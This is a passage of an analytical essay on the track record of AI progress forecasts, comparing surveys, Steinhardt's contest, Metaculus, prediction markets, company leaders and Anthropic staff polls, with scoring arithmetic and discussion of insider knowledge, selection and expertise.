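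One apparent underestimate may come partly from a baseline that was too low. Todd writes that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. The panel's question about work gave participants a baseline of 2% from an early version of a study, but a later version implied about 4.1% for November 2024. If Todd is using the same measure, forecasters who said 4% overestimated growth, because they expected AI use to double and it grew by about 40% from the revised baseline.

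The long-range forecasts have the same bias as the date questions on Metaculus, because in 2026 a forecast for 2030 can already have proved too low but not too high. This bias makes the general pattern look stronger than it is, but it can't explain all of it, because some of the forecasts Todd examined were for the end of 2025, which has passed. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the best score passed most forecasts for the end of 2026 a year early.

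A period of fast progress also favours forecasters who habitually expect it. Suppose one forecaster always predicts that a field will advance at one and a half times its past rate, and another always predicts three-quarters of it. If the field speeds up to twice its past rate, the first is off by a factor of 1.3 and the second by 2.7. If it slows to half its past rate, the first is off by a factor of 3 and the second by 1.5. Neither has learned anything about the field, so which one does better depends entirely on the period. A forecaster's accuracy over eighteen months of rapid progress therefore can't show whether they understood why AI would speed up or simply always predict fast progress.

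The company leaders are the hardest group to compare, because they predicted events such as AI writing 90% of code, while the panel predicted benchmark scores. Still, the sizes of the errors give Todd some support. By his six-to-18-month rule, the leaders were too early by a factor of three at most. The panel's experts expected a score of 75% on FrontierMath to take more than five years, but it took about one, so they were too late by a factor of about five.

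The rule of multiplying leaders' timelines by one to three fits several of their predictions that came true, including OpenAI's research intern, which arrived on time. It works less well for failures such as Musk's prediction for 2025, because a rule based on events that have happened can't be used to estimate how late the others will be. The rule also has no probability attached, and its range becomes very wide for longer forecasts. A prediction of five years becomes a range of five to 15.

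## How did open contests, platforms and markets do?

Contests, platforms and markets let almost anyone forecast, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute chose the participants in its tournament and panel. Some have run questions on the same benchmarks for several years, so we can check whether their crowds learned from their mistakes and did better than researchers who knew the benchmarks well.

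### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, ran a contest in which outside forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks. Two were MATH, which his research group had created, and MMLU. The other two were Something Something v2, which tests whether a model can recognise what is happening in a video, and a version of CIFAR-10 that tests whether a model can still identify pictures altered slightly to fool it.

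The forecasters used Hypermind, a forecasting platform, and made predictions for June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. On MATH, they had thought even a score of 20% extremely unlikely, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI.

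Google published the 50.3% result on the day of the deadline. If it had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked much better. But the forecasters had also predicted 52% for June 2025, and AI almost reached that score three years early. Getting that close took less than 11 months instead of about 46, a delay ratio of about 0.2.

Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. The best model scored 6.9% on MATH when the contest began, and he called 52% by 2025 "wild". When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt thinks most machine learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters, because he believes he was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. That is plausible, but he didn't record a numerical forecast of his own in 2021, and Planned Obsolescence found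 no advance predictions from other researchers.

The forecasters had little reason to work hard, since each benchmark had a prize fund of $5,000, or about $20 per person for each deadline. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty they could express. But forecasters working under better conditions underestimated progress too. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, who used software without that limit. Google's 2022 result on MATH was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

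### An insider joins in

In July 2022, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group making his own forecasts of ML benchmarks for June 2023 (Steinhardt 2022, *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*).

| Forecaster | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus median | 74% | Similar to Steinhardt's |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

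On MMLU, Steinhardt benefited from knowing recent research. DeepMind's model Chinchilla held the record, with 67.5%. But Minerva, the Google model that had done so well on MATH, was much better at science and mathematics, which make up 19 of the test's 57 subjects. Minerva scored 75.0% on those subjects and Chinchilla scored 54.9%. A single model with the strengths of both would therefore score

67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

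Hypermind's median forecast for a year later was lower than that. Steinhardt publicly pointed this out about a month before entries closed, but the result still fell far outside the Hypermind forecasters' range.

He calculated that MATH scores had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, which would give 85% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big jump, so he assumed 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. He also added up the gains from improvements that researchers could make fairly easily, such as better ways of choosing among a model's attempts, and again got 71%. He then raised his median to 73%, partly because the Metaculus crowd said 74%, and this made his forecast slightly less accurate.

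Steinhardt judged that he and Metaculus had done about equally well, ahead of both groups in the 2022 tournament, with Hypermind last. Two questions are too few to establish such a ranking. He could also settle ambiguous cases on the questions he was forecasting, which he admitted was "a bit sketchy".

Even Metaculus' forecasts for later years were too low. In July 2022, its median forecast for the best MATH score in June 2025 was 88%. The best score had already reached 94.8% by January 2025, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

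### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, ran a larger survey with members of the AI Futures Project from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded. Epoch AI found that 73% of them claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but 80% of those had five years or less, so only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than the 2047 date from the survey of researchers.

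The last column of the table is the improvement they predicted divided by the actual improvement, so a number below 1 means they expected too little.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Result | Predicted ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
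| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |

The median forecast was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The FrontierMath result was partly luck, because forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3, midway through the survey, were generally too low and later ones too high. Still, the forecasters did much better than Todd, who in August 2025 still expected only 32% by the end of 2026.

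The Cybench forecast was the worst of the five. Some respondents thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at these tasks may also be good at cyberattacks. The survey also gave respondents an outdated record of 35%, because the organisers didn't know that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% for an OpenAI model. If respondents had predicted the same gain of 27 points from 45%, their forecast would have been 72%, with half the error.

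The starting value for the revenue forecast also used an outdated figure for OpenAI, from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting value. The outdated figure therefore explains about 40% of the shortfall, and the rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents overestimated the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and the result was about 0.6%.

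Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. Experience of forecasting AI may have mattered more. Cotra came third out of 413, and three members of the AI Futures Project who gave their names came 10th, 16th and 41st, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. However, their organisation had helped to design the survey. Lifland chose the scoring method and was in charge of deciding the results, so he kept his own forecasts anonymous.

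### How wide should a range be?

About a third of the respondents to each question also gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. The share of ranges that contained it varied from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Over the seven questions with a numerical answer, 702 of 906 ranges (77%) contained the result, close to the 80% that perfect calibration would produce.

The readers who took Carlini's quiz in late 2024 look much less well calibrated. Carlini asked 30 questions about 2027 and 2030 and found their 90% ranges too narrow throughout, including on the question about programming contests. Some people were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. OpenAI reached the top of that range in October 2025.

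Some answers to Carlini's quiz were probably already wrong when people gave them. On programming contests, a few readers set an upper limit below the 50th percentile, a level Carlini thinks AI had already passed. By February 2025, a good model from the Chinese company DeepSeek cost $1 per million tokens. Carlini expected prices to stay at least that low, so he thought anyone whose range left out $1 would probably be wrong. He hadn't yet graded the quiz, so these are only early signs of overconfidence.

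The comparison between the two groups isn't quite fair. Carlini asked about events two to five years away, while AI Digest asked about the following year and listed the current scores. AI Digest also made ranges optional, so the people who gave them may have had more practice.

### Metaculus and the markets

Metaculus publishes a median of its users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. It has also published a more complicated combination that gives more weight to people who have been accurate before.

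Studies of Metaculus's record on AI don't agree on a consistent bias. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a 2023 study that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy also published, describes two earlier analyses. One looked at 64 resolved AI questions in July 2021 and found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress sooner than it came. The other, from March 2023, compared Brier scores and found that the site's forecasts were less accurate for a group of AI questions than for its questions as a whole. The AI questions may simply have been harder.

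The crowd also erred in both directions in 2025. A Metaculus page from 2025 shows that at one point its median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of the year was 64.7%. The result was 40.7%. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the median was 51.9% in a snapshot of Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), which also lists related forecasts. jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* gives the year's best score as 37.2%. The forecasts kept changing, so these snapshots show that the crowd was sometimes too optimistic, but not how well it did over the whole year.

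A researcher at Epoch AI, which created the FrontierMath benchmark, made a similar mistake. He wrote in May 2025 that he expected the best score to be clearly above 50% by December. He thought 75% was a reasonable forecast, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. But a problem's level turned out to be a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Much of his error came from being a few months early, since AI scored 94% by September 2026.

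Forecasters made the opposite error on the Olympiad gold medal, which AI won sooner than they expected. In July 2022 the Metaculus crowd shortened its forecast from about ten years to about seven. It took three years, a delay ratio of about 0.4. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* rose by 20 points after a report, later retracted, that Google DeepMind had reached silver medal standard. It rose by another 30 when DeepMind confirmed the result in 2024. But the price was down to 45% a few days before OpenAI announced its gold-level result in July 2025.

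A forecast of 45% gets a Brier score of 0.30 and a log score of 0.80, slightly worse than a forecast of 50%. Christiano and Yudkowsky had much worse scores, but they made their forecasts more than three years earlier, before anyone knew about the silver medal, so the scores don't show that the traders had better judgement. The market had about 2,900 traders, so it wasn't short of participants.

Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet real money, mainly cover politics, sport and the economy, so a good overall record wouldn't show that their prices on AI questions are accurate. Still, market prices are generally hard to beat. *The copier line* examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting skill for people and AI systems. It found that 442 did worse than the market price they could see, and none clearly did better.

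### Why a crowd can beat most of its members

The median forecast is always at least as close to the result as half of the individual forecasts. If the result is above the median, everyone who gave a number below the median is further away, and the reverse is true if the result is below it. To beat the median consistently, a forecaster has to be in the more accurate half each time. If respondents' errors on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey were independent, at most about one in 32 would be closer than the median on all five.

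An average can do even better than this. For any set of forecasts,

(error of the average)² = average of (individual errors)² − variance of the forecasts

Combining forecasts helps much less when forecasters err in the same direction, as most of Hypermind's did on MATH. Suppose three people forecast scores of 20%, 40% and 75%, and the result is 50%. Their average is 45%, which is closer than any of the three forecasts because the overestimate cancels most of the underestimates. If they had forecast 10%, 15% and 20%, the average would be 15%, which is 35 points too low and further off than the highest forecast.

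Larger crowds don't solve the problem of shared errors. If N people's errors each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another, their average has

error variance = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Averaging 400 forecasts reduces the typical error by 95% if the forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, but by only 29% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, averaging just ten forecasts reduces the error by 26%. People who forecast AI read much of the same news and look at the same graphs, so their errors are probably highly correlated.

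Some methods of combining forecasts can even increase a shared error. Metaculus' more complicated method extremises the combined probability, meaning that it moves it further from 50%. This makes sense if each person knows something different, because all their evidence together justifies more confidence than any one of them has. One common formula is

new probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), with a greater than 1

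If a is 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. But a crowd that gave an Olympiad gold medal 8% would move to 2.5%, and its log score would worsen from 2.53 to 3.69. (The value of 1.5 is only an illustration.)

### Small crowds, locked-up money and disputed results

Many AI questions attract too few people for individual errors to cancel out. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), about MMLU, had 47 forecasters. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* had 63 traders when it gave a 70% chance to a doubling time below four and a half months. In a market that small, one confident person can move the price a lot, and others have little to gain by correcting it.

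Long deadlines distort prediction market prices because traders' money is tied up until the market closes. Suppose everyone is certain that an event won't happen within five years. A contract that pays $1 if it doesn't happen is worth only about 78 cents now to someone who could earn 5% a year elsewhere. The opposite contract could then stay at 22 cents, which would look like a 22% chance of an event that everyone has ruled out. On a one-year question, the distortion would be about five percentage points. A market can reduce the distortion by paying interest on traders' committed money.

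Disputes over results can change which forecasters look accurate. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its models by the end of 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI replaced its system of risk levels in April 2025, and a month later Binksmith and colleagues said they wouldn't be able to resolve the weapons question. But the final results counted all three questions as "yes".

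| How the weapons question counts | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| As "yes" | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Not at all | 0.14 | 0.47 |

If the weapons question is counted, the median respondent did slightly worse than someone who answered 50% to every question, but clearly better if it is left out. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category. Even benchmark questions can take time to settle. Metaculus closed its question about the 2025 MATH score in June 2025, then postponed the ruling from June to late August.

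Insiders who trade on confidential knowledge cause a different problem. A forecaster in the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament knew GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did, and chose not to forecast that benchmark. Someone else argued that prediction markets should encourage such people to take part, because their trades would make prices more accurate. A third objected that trading on the information would betray the company that had trusted them with it.

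Both arguments have some merit, but such trading would also make it harder to compare insiders with outsiders. If employees of AI companies trade in a market, its price reflects what they know, so it can no longer serve as an outside opinion. With real money at stake, outsiders who keep losing to insiders may stop trading, leaving even fewer people in the market.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasting systems could solve the shortage of forecasters. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one that took five minutes and $8 to produce a forecast with 212 sources. Alexander complains that markets and Metaculus cover only a few questions of general interest, whereas an AI system can answer any question someone asks.

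These systems are now close to the best human forecasters on general questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots on Metaculus by only 0.26 points per question that summer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the top ten, losing to the professionals by 12 points. De Neufville (2026) says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held half of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August 2026. He works with a company that makes one of those agents, but a year earlier he had doubted that such systems could compete.

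There is much less evidence about how well bots forecast AI. The FutureEval tournaments include questions about AI, science, health and geopolitics, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*. But the main scores combine all the subjects, so a bot could do well overall while making the same mistakes about AI as the crowds did.

Some systems may also get much of their accuracy from the crowds. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that one model's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a commercial reason to be critical. But the objection matters particularly for questions about AI, because many have no active market to copy.

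## Why would closeness to the work help or mislead?

The forecaster who knew GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did had an obvious advantage on that question. Closeness to the work could also affect forecasts in less obvious ways. Insiders may gain from announcing an early date, or may have joined the field because they already expected fast progress. They may also know the problems with one method so well that they overlook another. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

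| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Private knowledge | Insiders do better on questions about the next few months, and lose the advantage once a company publishes its results |
| Incentives | People say one thing in public and another in private |
| Selection | Insiders expected fast progress before they joined, and expect it whether or not it comes |
| Narrow expertise | Insiders do worst when progress comes from a method other than their own |

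### How much was early knowledge of o3 worth?

The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research group on the effects of AI, is also working on forecasts of AI progress. Anthropic writes that the institute has information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". Outsiders can't usually measure how much such information helps with forecasting, but they can estimate it from OpenAI's announcement of o3 on December 20, 2024.

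AI Digest opened its survey of predictions for the end of 2025 three weeks before the announcement. Of the ranked respondents, 138 answered before the announcement, with only public information, and 275 answered afterwards, when they had learned something that OpenAI's staff already knew.

The news made the biggest difference on FrontierMath, where the best score had been 2%. Binksmith and colleagues put o3's score at 24%, already above the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025. The actual score then was 40.7%. Epoch AI found that the earlier group's median was about 30 points too low and the later group's about 10 points too high, which implies medians of roughly 11% and 51%.

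The earlier group expected AI to score 11% at the end of 2025, but AI passed that in December 2024, so their forecast was about a year too slow. The later group expected 51% at the end of 2025. AI reached that score within the next nine months, since it had reached 94% by September 2026, so their forecast was at most nine months too fast. Knowing about o3 therefore reduced the error by three to 12 months.

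Six months of extra knowledge is a lot for a forecast one year ahead, but it covers only 2.5% of a 20-year forecast. Private knowledge therefore can't explain why insiders and outsiders disagree by decades about AGI. It also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's staff may not have known the FrontierMath score for long, because Epoch AI had released the benchmark only about a month before the announcement. However, OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and could have tested models on it earlier.

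The survey's overall ranking also suggests that the news about o3 helped. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo came 41st overall and eighth among those who answered before the announcement. The top 41 therefore included eight people who answered before it (6% of that group) and 33 who answered after it (12%), so people who knew about o3 were about twice as likely to finish that high. But good judgement could make up for not knowing, since Cotra came third with forecasts she had registered on December 13, before the announcement. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

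People also overreacted to o3. In an early snapshot of the Manifold market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a handful of traders gave a 59% chance of a score of 50% or more. In what appears to be a later snapshot of the same market, with more traders, the price implied a 57% chance of a score below 35%. The result was between 35% and 50%, in a range that traders had given a 12% chance in the first snapshot and 9% in the second.

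Some of the overreaction came from OpenAI's own figures. When Epoch AI ran its own test of o3, the model's best score was 18.7%. The later group had expected a gain of about 27 points during 2025. If they had added that gain to 18.7% instead of 24%, they would have forecast about 46% and halved their error. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues excluded that score because the model had five attempts at each problem. Employees who see only their company's internal scores can be misled in the same way, especially if they don't know how colleagues ran the test.

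Respondents chose when to answer, so this wasn't a true experiment. Those who answered later had also seen up to a month of other news, and AI Digest updated the reference scores while the survey was open. The comparison shows how much one piece of inside information helped people who mostly didn't work at OpenAI, but not how well OpenAI's staff would have used it.

### Do insiders forecast differently in private?

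A company raising money or hiring has a reason to predict fast progress. One that fears regulation may play down dangerous abilities, and an academic may avoid predicting an early date for fear of ridicule. These incentives conflict, so one of them can explain almost any public forecast afterwards. A better test of their influence is to compare people's public statements with forecasts they made for another audience.

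Financial projections are one such case. In September 2024 OpenAI projected revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025. Its annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion at the start of 2025. To meet the projection, that rate would have had to reach about $18 billion by the end of the year if revenue grew by the same amount each month, or $21 billion if it grew by the same percentage. The actual rate at the end of the year was about $20 billion. Anthropic reportedly projected an annualised $1 billion for the end of 2024 and reached about $0.9 billion. Neither company seems to have exaggerated much.

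Outsiders who distrusted these numbers did worse. AI Digest included OpenAI's projection in the background information for its survey, but the median respondent expected only $16 billion in revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, less than the projection implied for OpenAI alone. However, a company has some control over its own revenue, and investors will notice if it falls short. Neither applies to interview remarks about AGI, so accurate revenue projections don't show that those remarks are honest.

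There is also a little evidence about the incentive to play down danger. Epoch AI read respondents' explanations of their Cybench forecasts and concluded that many had overestimated companies' reluctance to publish high scores. It suspects they made the same mistake, to a lesser degree, when forecasting OpenAI's ratings of its models' ability to help people make biological and other weapons.

Surveyed researchers predicted that a famous open problem in mathematics would be solved almost 30 years later than it was. They probably believed their forecast, since they usually answer anonymously and fear of ridicule should matter less when nobody can identify the forecaster.

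Company leaders are harder to test, because we rarely have a private and a public forecast from the same person in the same month. Amodei's decision to buy less computing power than his fastest forecasts would justify suggests that he was less certain than he sounded. But most of Anthropic's staff said in an internal poll that AI could take over at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030, so even if Amodei exaggerates in public, most of his employees seem to hold similarly bold views. Employees who hold shares will gain if the company succeeds, which may make them more optimistic, and Anthropic both ran and published the poll. Incentives may therefore affect what leaders announce, and how firmly, more than what they believe.

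### Do AI companies attract people who expect fast progress?

The poll of Anthropic's staff comes from *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which asked 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions in August 2026.

| Question | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28%, among those with jobs |
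| Think AI could do 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | Over half | 5%, among workers |
| Say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26%, among those who use AI at work |
| Growth of US output in 2030 implied by the median respondent's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The two polls aren't fully comparable. According to a Korean summary, 박 (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, only the public could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and the analysis left them out. Counting them as people who don't expect a Nobel-level discovery would reduce the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The staff came from every department, so many of them don't build AI systems and aren't strictly insiders. These differences don't come close to explaining the 52-point gap.

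The gap is not unique to Anthropic. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in an interview that the difference between the public and AI experts was "night and day". But she was talking mainly about whether AI will be good for people, and someone who dreads AI can still expect it to progress quickly.

Selection is a natural explanation, because people who think AI will soon transform science have more reason to work at an AI company. We can calculate how strong the selection would have to be if nobody changed their mind after joining:

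(0.91 / 0.09) ÷ (0.39 / 0.61) ≈ 16

People who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would have to be about 16 times as likely to work at Anthropic as people who don't. But Anthropic doesn't hire at random from the American public. If 70% of the people it might hire already expected such a discovery, a factor of about four would be enough.

AI Impacts found a similar pattern in 2015, when it compared public predictions by researchers working on AGI with those of other AI researchers. The AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner, by about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and by 60 years or more among the least optimistic. Private knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference, because both groups knew the technology and neither had an unreleased system close to AGI. People probably chose to work on AGI because they thought it was achievable, but they may also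 have thought about the question more carefully than colleagues who worked on problems such as handwriting recognition.

Sacher and colleagues prefer another explanation for their results, that Anthropic's staff have had a different experience of AI. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. They also linked AI doing more of their own work to higher unemployment in a similar way, so they don't seem to have different theories of the economy. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve and how much time it would save.

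Anthropic's staff have seen more change at work than most people. Wilmers and colleagues found that the company was producing more code, processing more contracts and closing more deals per salesperson. They also tracked individual employees over time and found that each person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Someone who has watched this happen for a year might reasonably expect more of it. But experience at a company that has reorganised itself around AI could be a poor guide to other workplaces.

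Even the public's expectations can change quickly. When Morning Consult, the polling company, repeated the survey on September 17–24 with 7,613 adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%. That is more than sampling error would usually produce in polls of this size. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in the same month, though we can't tell from the poll whether that caused the rise. The 91% were right within weeks if a Millennium Prize proof counts as a Nobel-level discovery, but it is too early to judge them if the discovery has to be in a subject that has a Nobel Prize.

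Selection doesn't necessarily make people bad at forecasting. The AI Digest respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as the rest, even though they gave higher forecasts for the benchmarks. Scores on some benchmarks rose faster than the median forecast and others more slowly, which probably kept either group from gaining much of an advantage.

People can also expect AGI to be far off without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. He disagrees with Lifland largely because he thinks benchmark scores are weaker evidence of how close AGI is than Lifland does. So a company that hires people who expect AGI soon may not end up with staff who overestimate next year's benchmark scores.

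The mix of people at a company can also change. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) distinguishes the company's "true believers" from people attracted by its stock market listing. If employees differ from the public mostly because of what they believed before joining, those attracted by the listing should give answers closer to the public's. They should come to agree with their colleagues over time if the difference comes mostly from experience at the company.

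### When does expertise get in the way?

Specialists know a lot about why a problem is hard, which can mislead them when someone solves it another way. LeCun knew how little information text contains about tables, and expected models to need some other source of knowledge about the physical world. Similarly, some respondents to the AI Digest survey gave low forecasts for the computer-use tasks in OSWorld because they knew language models were poor at interpreting images. But a model can do many of the tasks by typing commands, without looking at the screen, and the best score almost tripled in a year.

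Knowing the task doesn't always help either. Three Fields Medalists judged the FrontierMath problems exceptionally difficult. One of them, Terence Tao, thought that "in the near term basically the only way to solve them" without a specialist was to pair someone like a graduate student with AI and algebra software. Within weeks, o3 solved about a fifth of the benchmark. By September 2026, AI had solved 94%, which must include at least three-quarters of the research-level problems, since those make up only about a quarter of the total.

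Tao gave no date, so he may have been right if he meant the hardest problems over the next few months. He was also right that the problems are hard for people. But FrontierMath checks only the final answer, and Epoch AI notes that models can sometimes guess it from an informal argument. A mathematician who judges a problem by how hard the answer is to prove may miss this shortcut.

Tetlock's research suggests a more general reason why specialists go wrong. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he scored more than 80,000 probabilities given by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They easily beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing, but hardly beat well-informed people from other fields, and they did worse than simple statistical extrapolation. Their accuracy depended more on how they thought than on how much they knew. Those Tetlock called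 "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. Hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-term forecasts in their own field, perhaps because knowing more gave them more arguments for the theory they already held.

Explaining LeCun's record by calling him a hedgehog would be choosing the label after seeing the result. The researchers who believed most firmly that larger models and more data would keep producing new abilities were also hedgehogs, and they did better than most foxes on the benchmarks. Relying on a single big idea works well for as long as the idea is right. Tetlock's finding is an average over many subjects and two decades, so it is a reason to be wary of confident specialists in general, but it can't be used to decide which of two confident specialists to believe.

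Forecasting seems to be a separate skill. Most superforecasters earned the title in Tetlock's geopolitical tournaments of the early 2010s. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites research from 2015 which found that they stayed accurate for several years, which luck would not explain. But those questions were about politics, where a good forecaster can often start from how often similar events have happened. Forecasters had no such record to start from for a machine winning an Olympiad gold medal, and in the 2022 tournament the superforecasters gave that event a lower probability than the AI experts did.

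The best-known comparison between top forecasters and insiders is also weaker evidence than it sounds. People often repeat that superforecasters beat American intelligence analysts, who had access to secret information, by 30%. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin found in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) that the amateurs' forecasts were combined with a sophisticated formula, while the analysts used a prediction market with little trading. When the amateurs also traded in a market, the two groups did about equally well. That removes most of the evidence that the amateurs were better, but it also means that secret information gave the analysts no visible advantage.

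Subject specialists and skilled generalists can also make the same mistake. Epoch AI mentions a study in which biology experts and superforecasters both greatly underestimated how much AI would help non-experts with dangerous biology. Neither group had tried the models on the task, and doing so may have helped more than either kind of skill.

### Explanations that predict the same result

Several of these explanations fit the same evidence. Anthropic's staff may expect more of AI because they have seen unreleased models, because they use AI all day, because they stand to gain if it succeeds, or because they already expected more before they applied. Any of the four would produce something like the 91% in the poll. Similarly, either knowledge or a habit of expecting fast progress could have produced the AI experts' lead over superforecasters in 2022.

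Asking forecasters different questions could separate some of these explanations. If private knowledge matters, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic should each forecast their own company's next model more accurately than the other company's staff do. Selection would not produce this difference, because both companies attract people who expect a lot of AI. Forecasts about fields where AI is advancing slowly would also help, since knowledge should lower insiders' forecasts there, while a general belief in fast progress would keep them high.

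Selection and experience are harder to separate, because a single poll measures both. Anthropic could ask new employees for forecasts on their first day and again a year later, much as Wilmers and colleagues followed individual employees' output. If the answers hardly changed, the staff already held their expectations when they joined. If they came to expect faster progress, that change would have to be compared with the change among similar people who didn't join, because in 2026 almost everyone who follows AI has moved their forecast dates earlier.

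## What can be said about AGI dates that have not come due?

In 2026, most people who follow AI closely moved their AGI dates earlier, and nobody can score the new dates yet. But we can partly check a forecast before its deadline by looking for earlier events that it predicts or implies. Its author may also have revised it, and revisions can expose mistakes. If the forecast came with probabilities, some of the probability should be on dates that have already passed. If someone gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2026, its absence counts slightly against them.

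### What the dates refer to

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who appear in the table, co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. Hassabis leads it.

| Forecaster and date | What should arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, December 2011 | AGI at roughly human level | Mean 2028, most likely year 2025 |
| Legg, late 2025 | "Minimal AGI", an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do | 50% chance by 2028 |
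| Hinton, May 2023 | AI smarter than people | In 5 to 20 years, so 2028 to 2043 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI", which matches or beats Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a goal |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | AI with all the mental abilities people have | 50% chance by the end of the decade |
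| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | Affordable AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| The same | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

These definitions differ enough to change the order of the dates. Legg's 2028 date is for "minimal AGI". He expects "full AGI", which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, to take another three to six years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. That means about 2031 to 2034. Hassabis's date is the end of the decade, and his definition is closer to full AGI, so he is probably slightly more optimistic than Legg.

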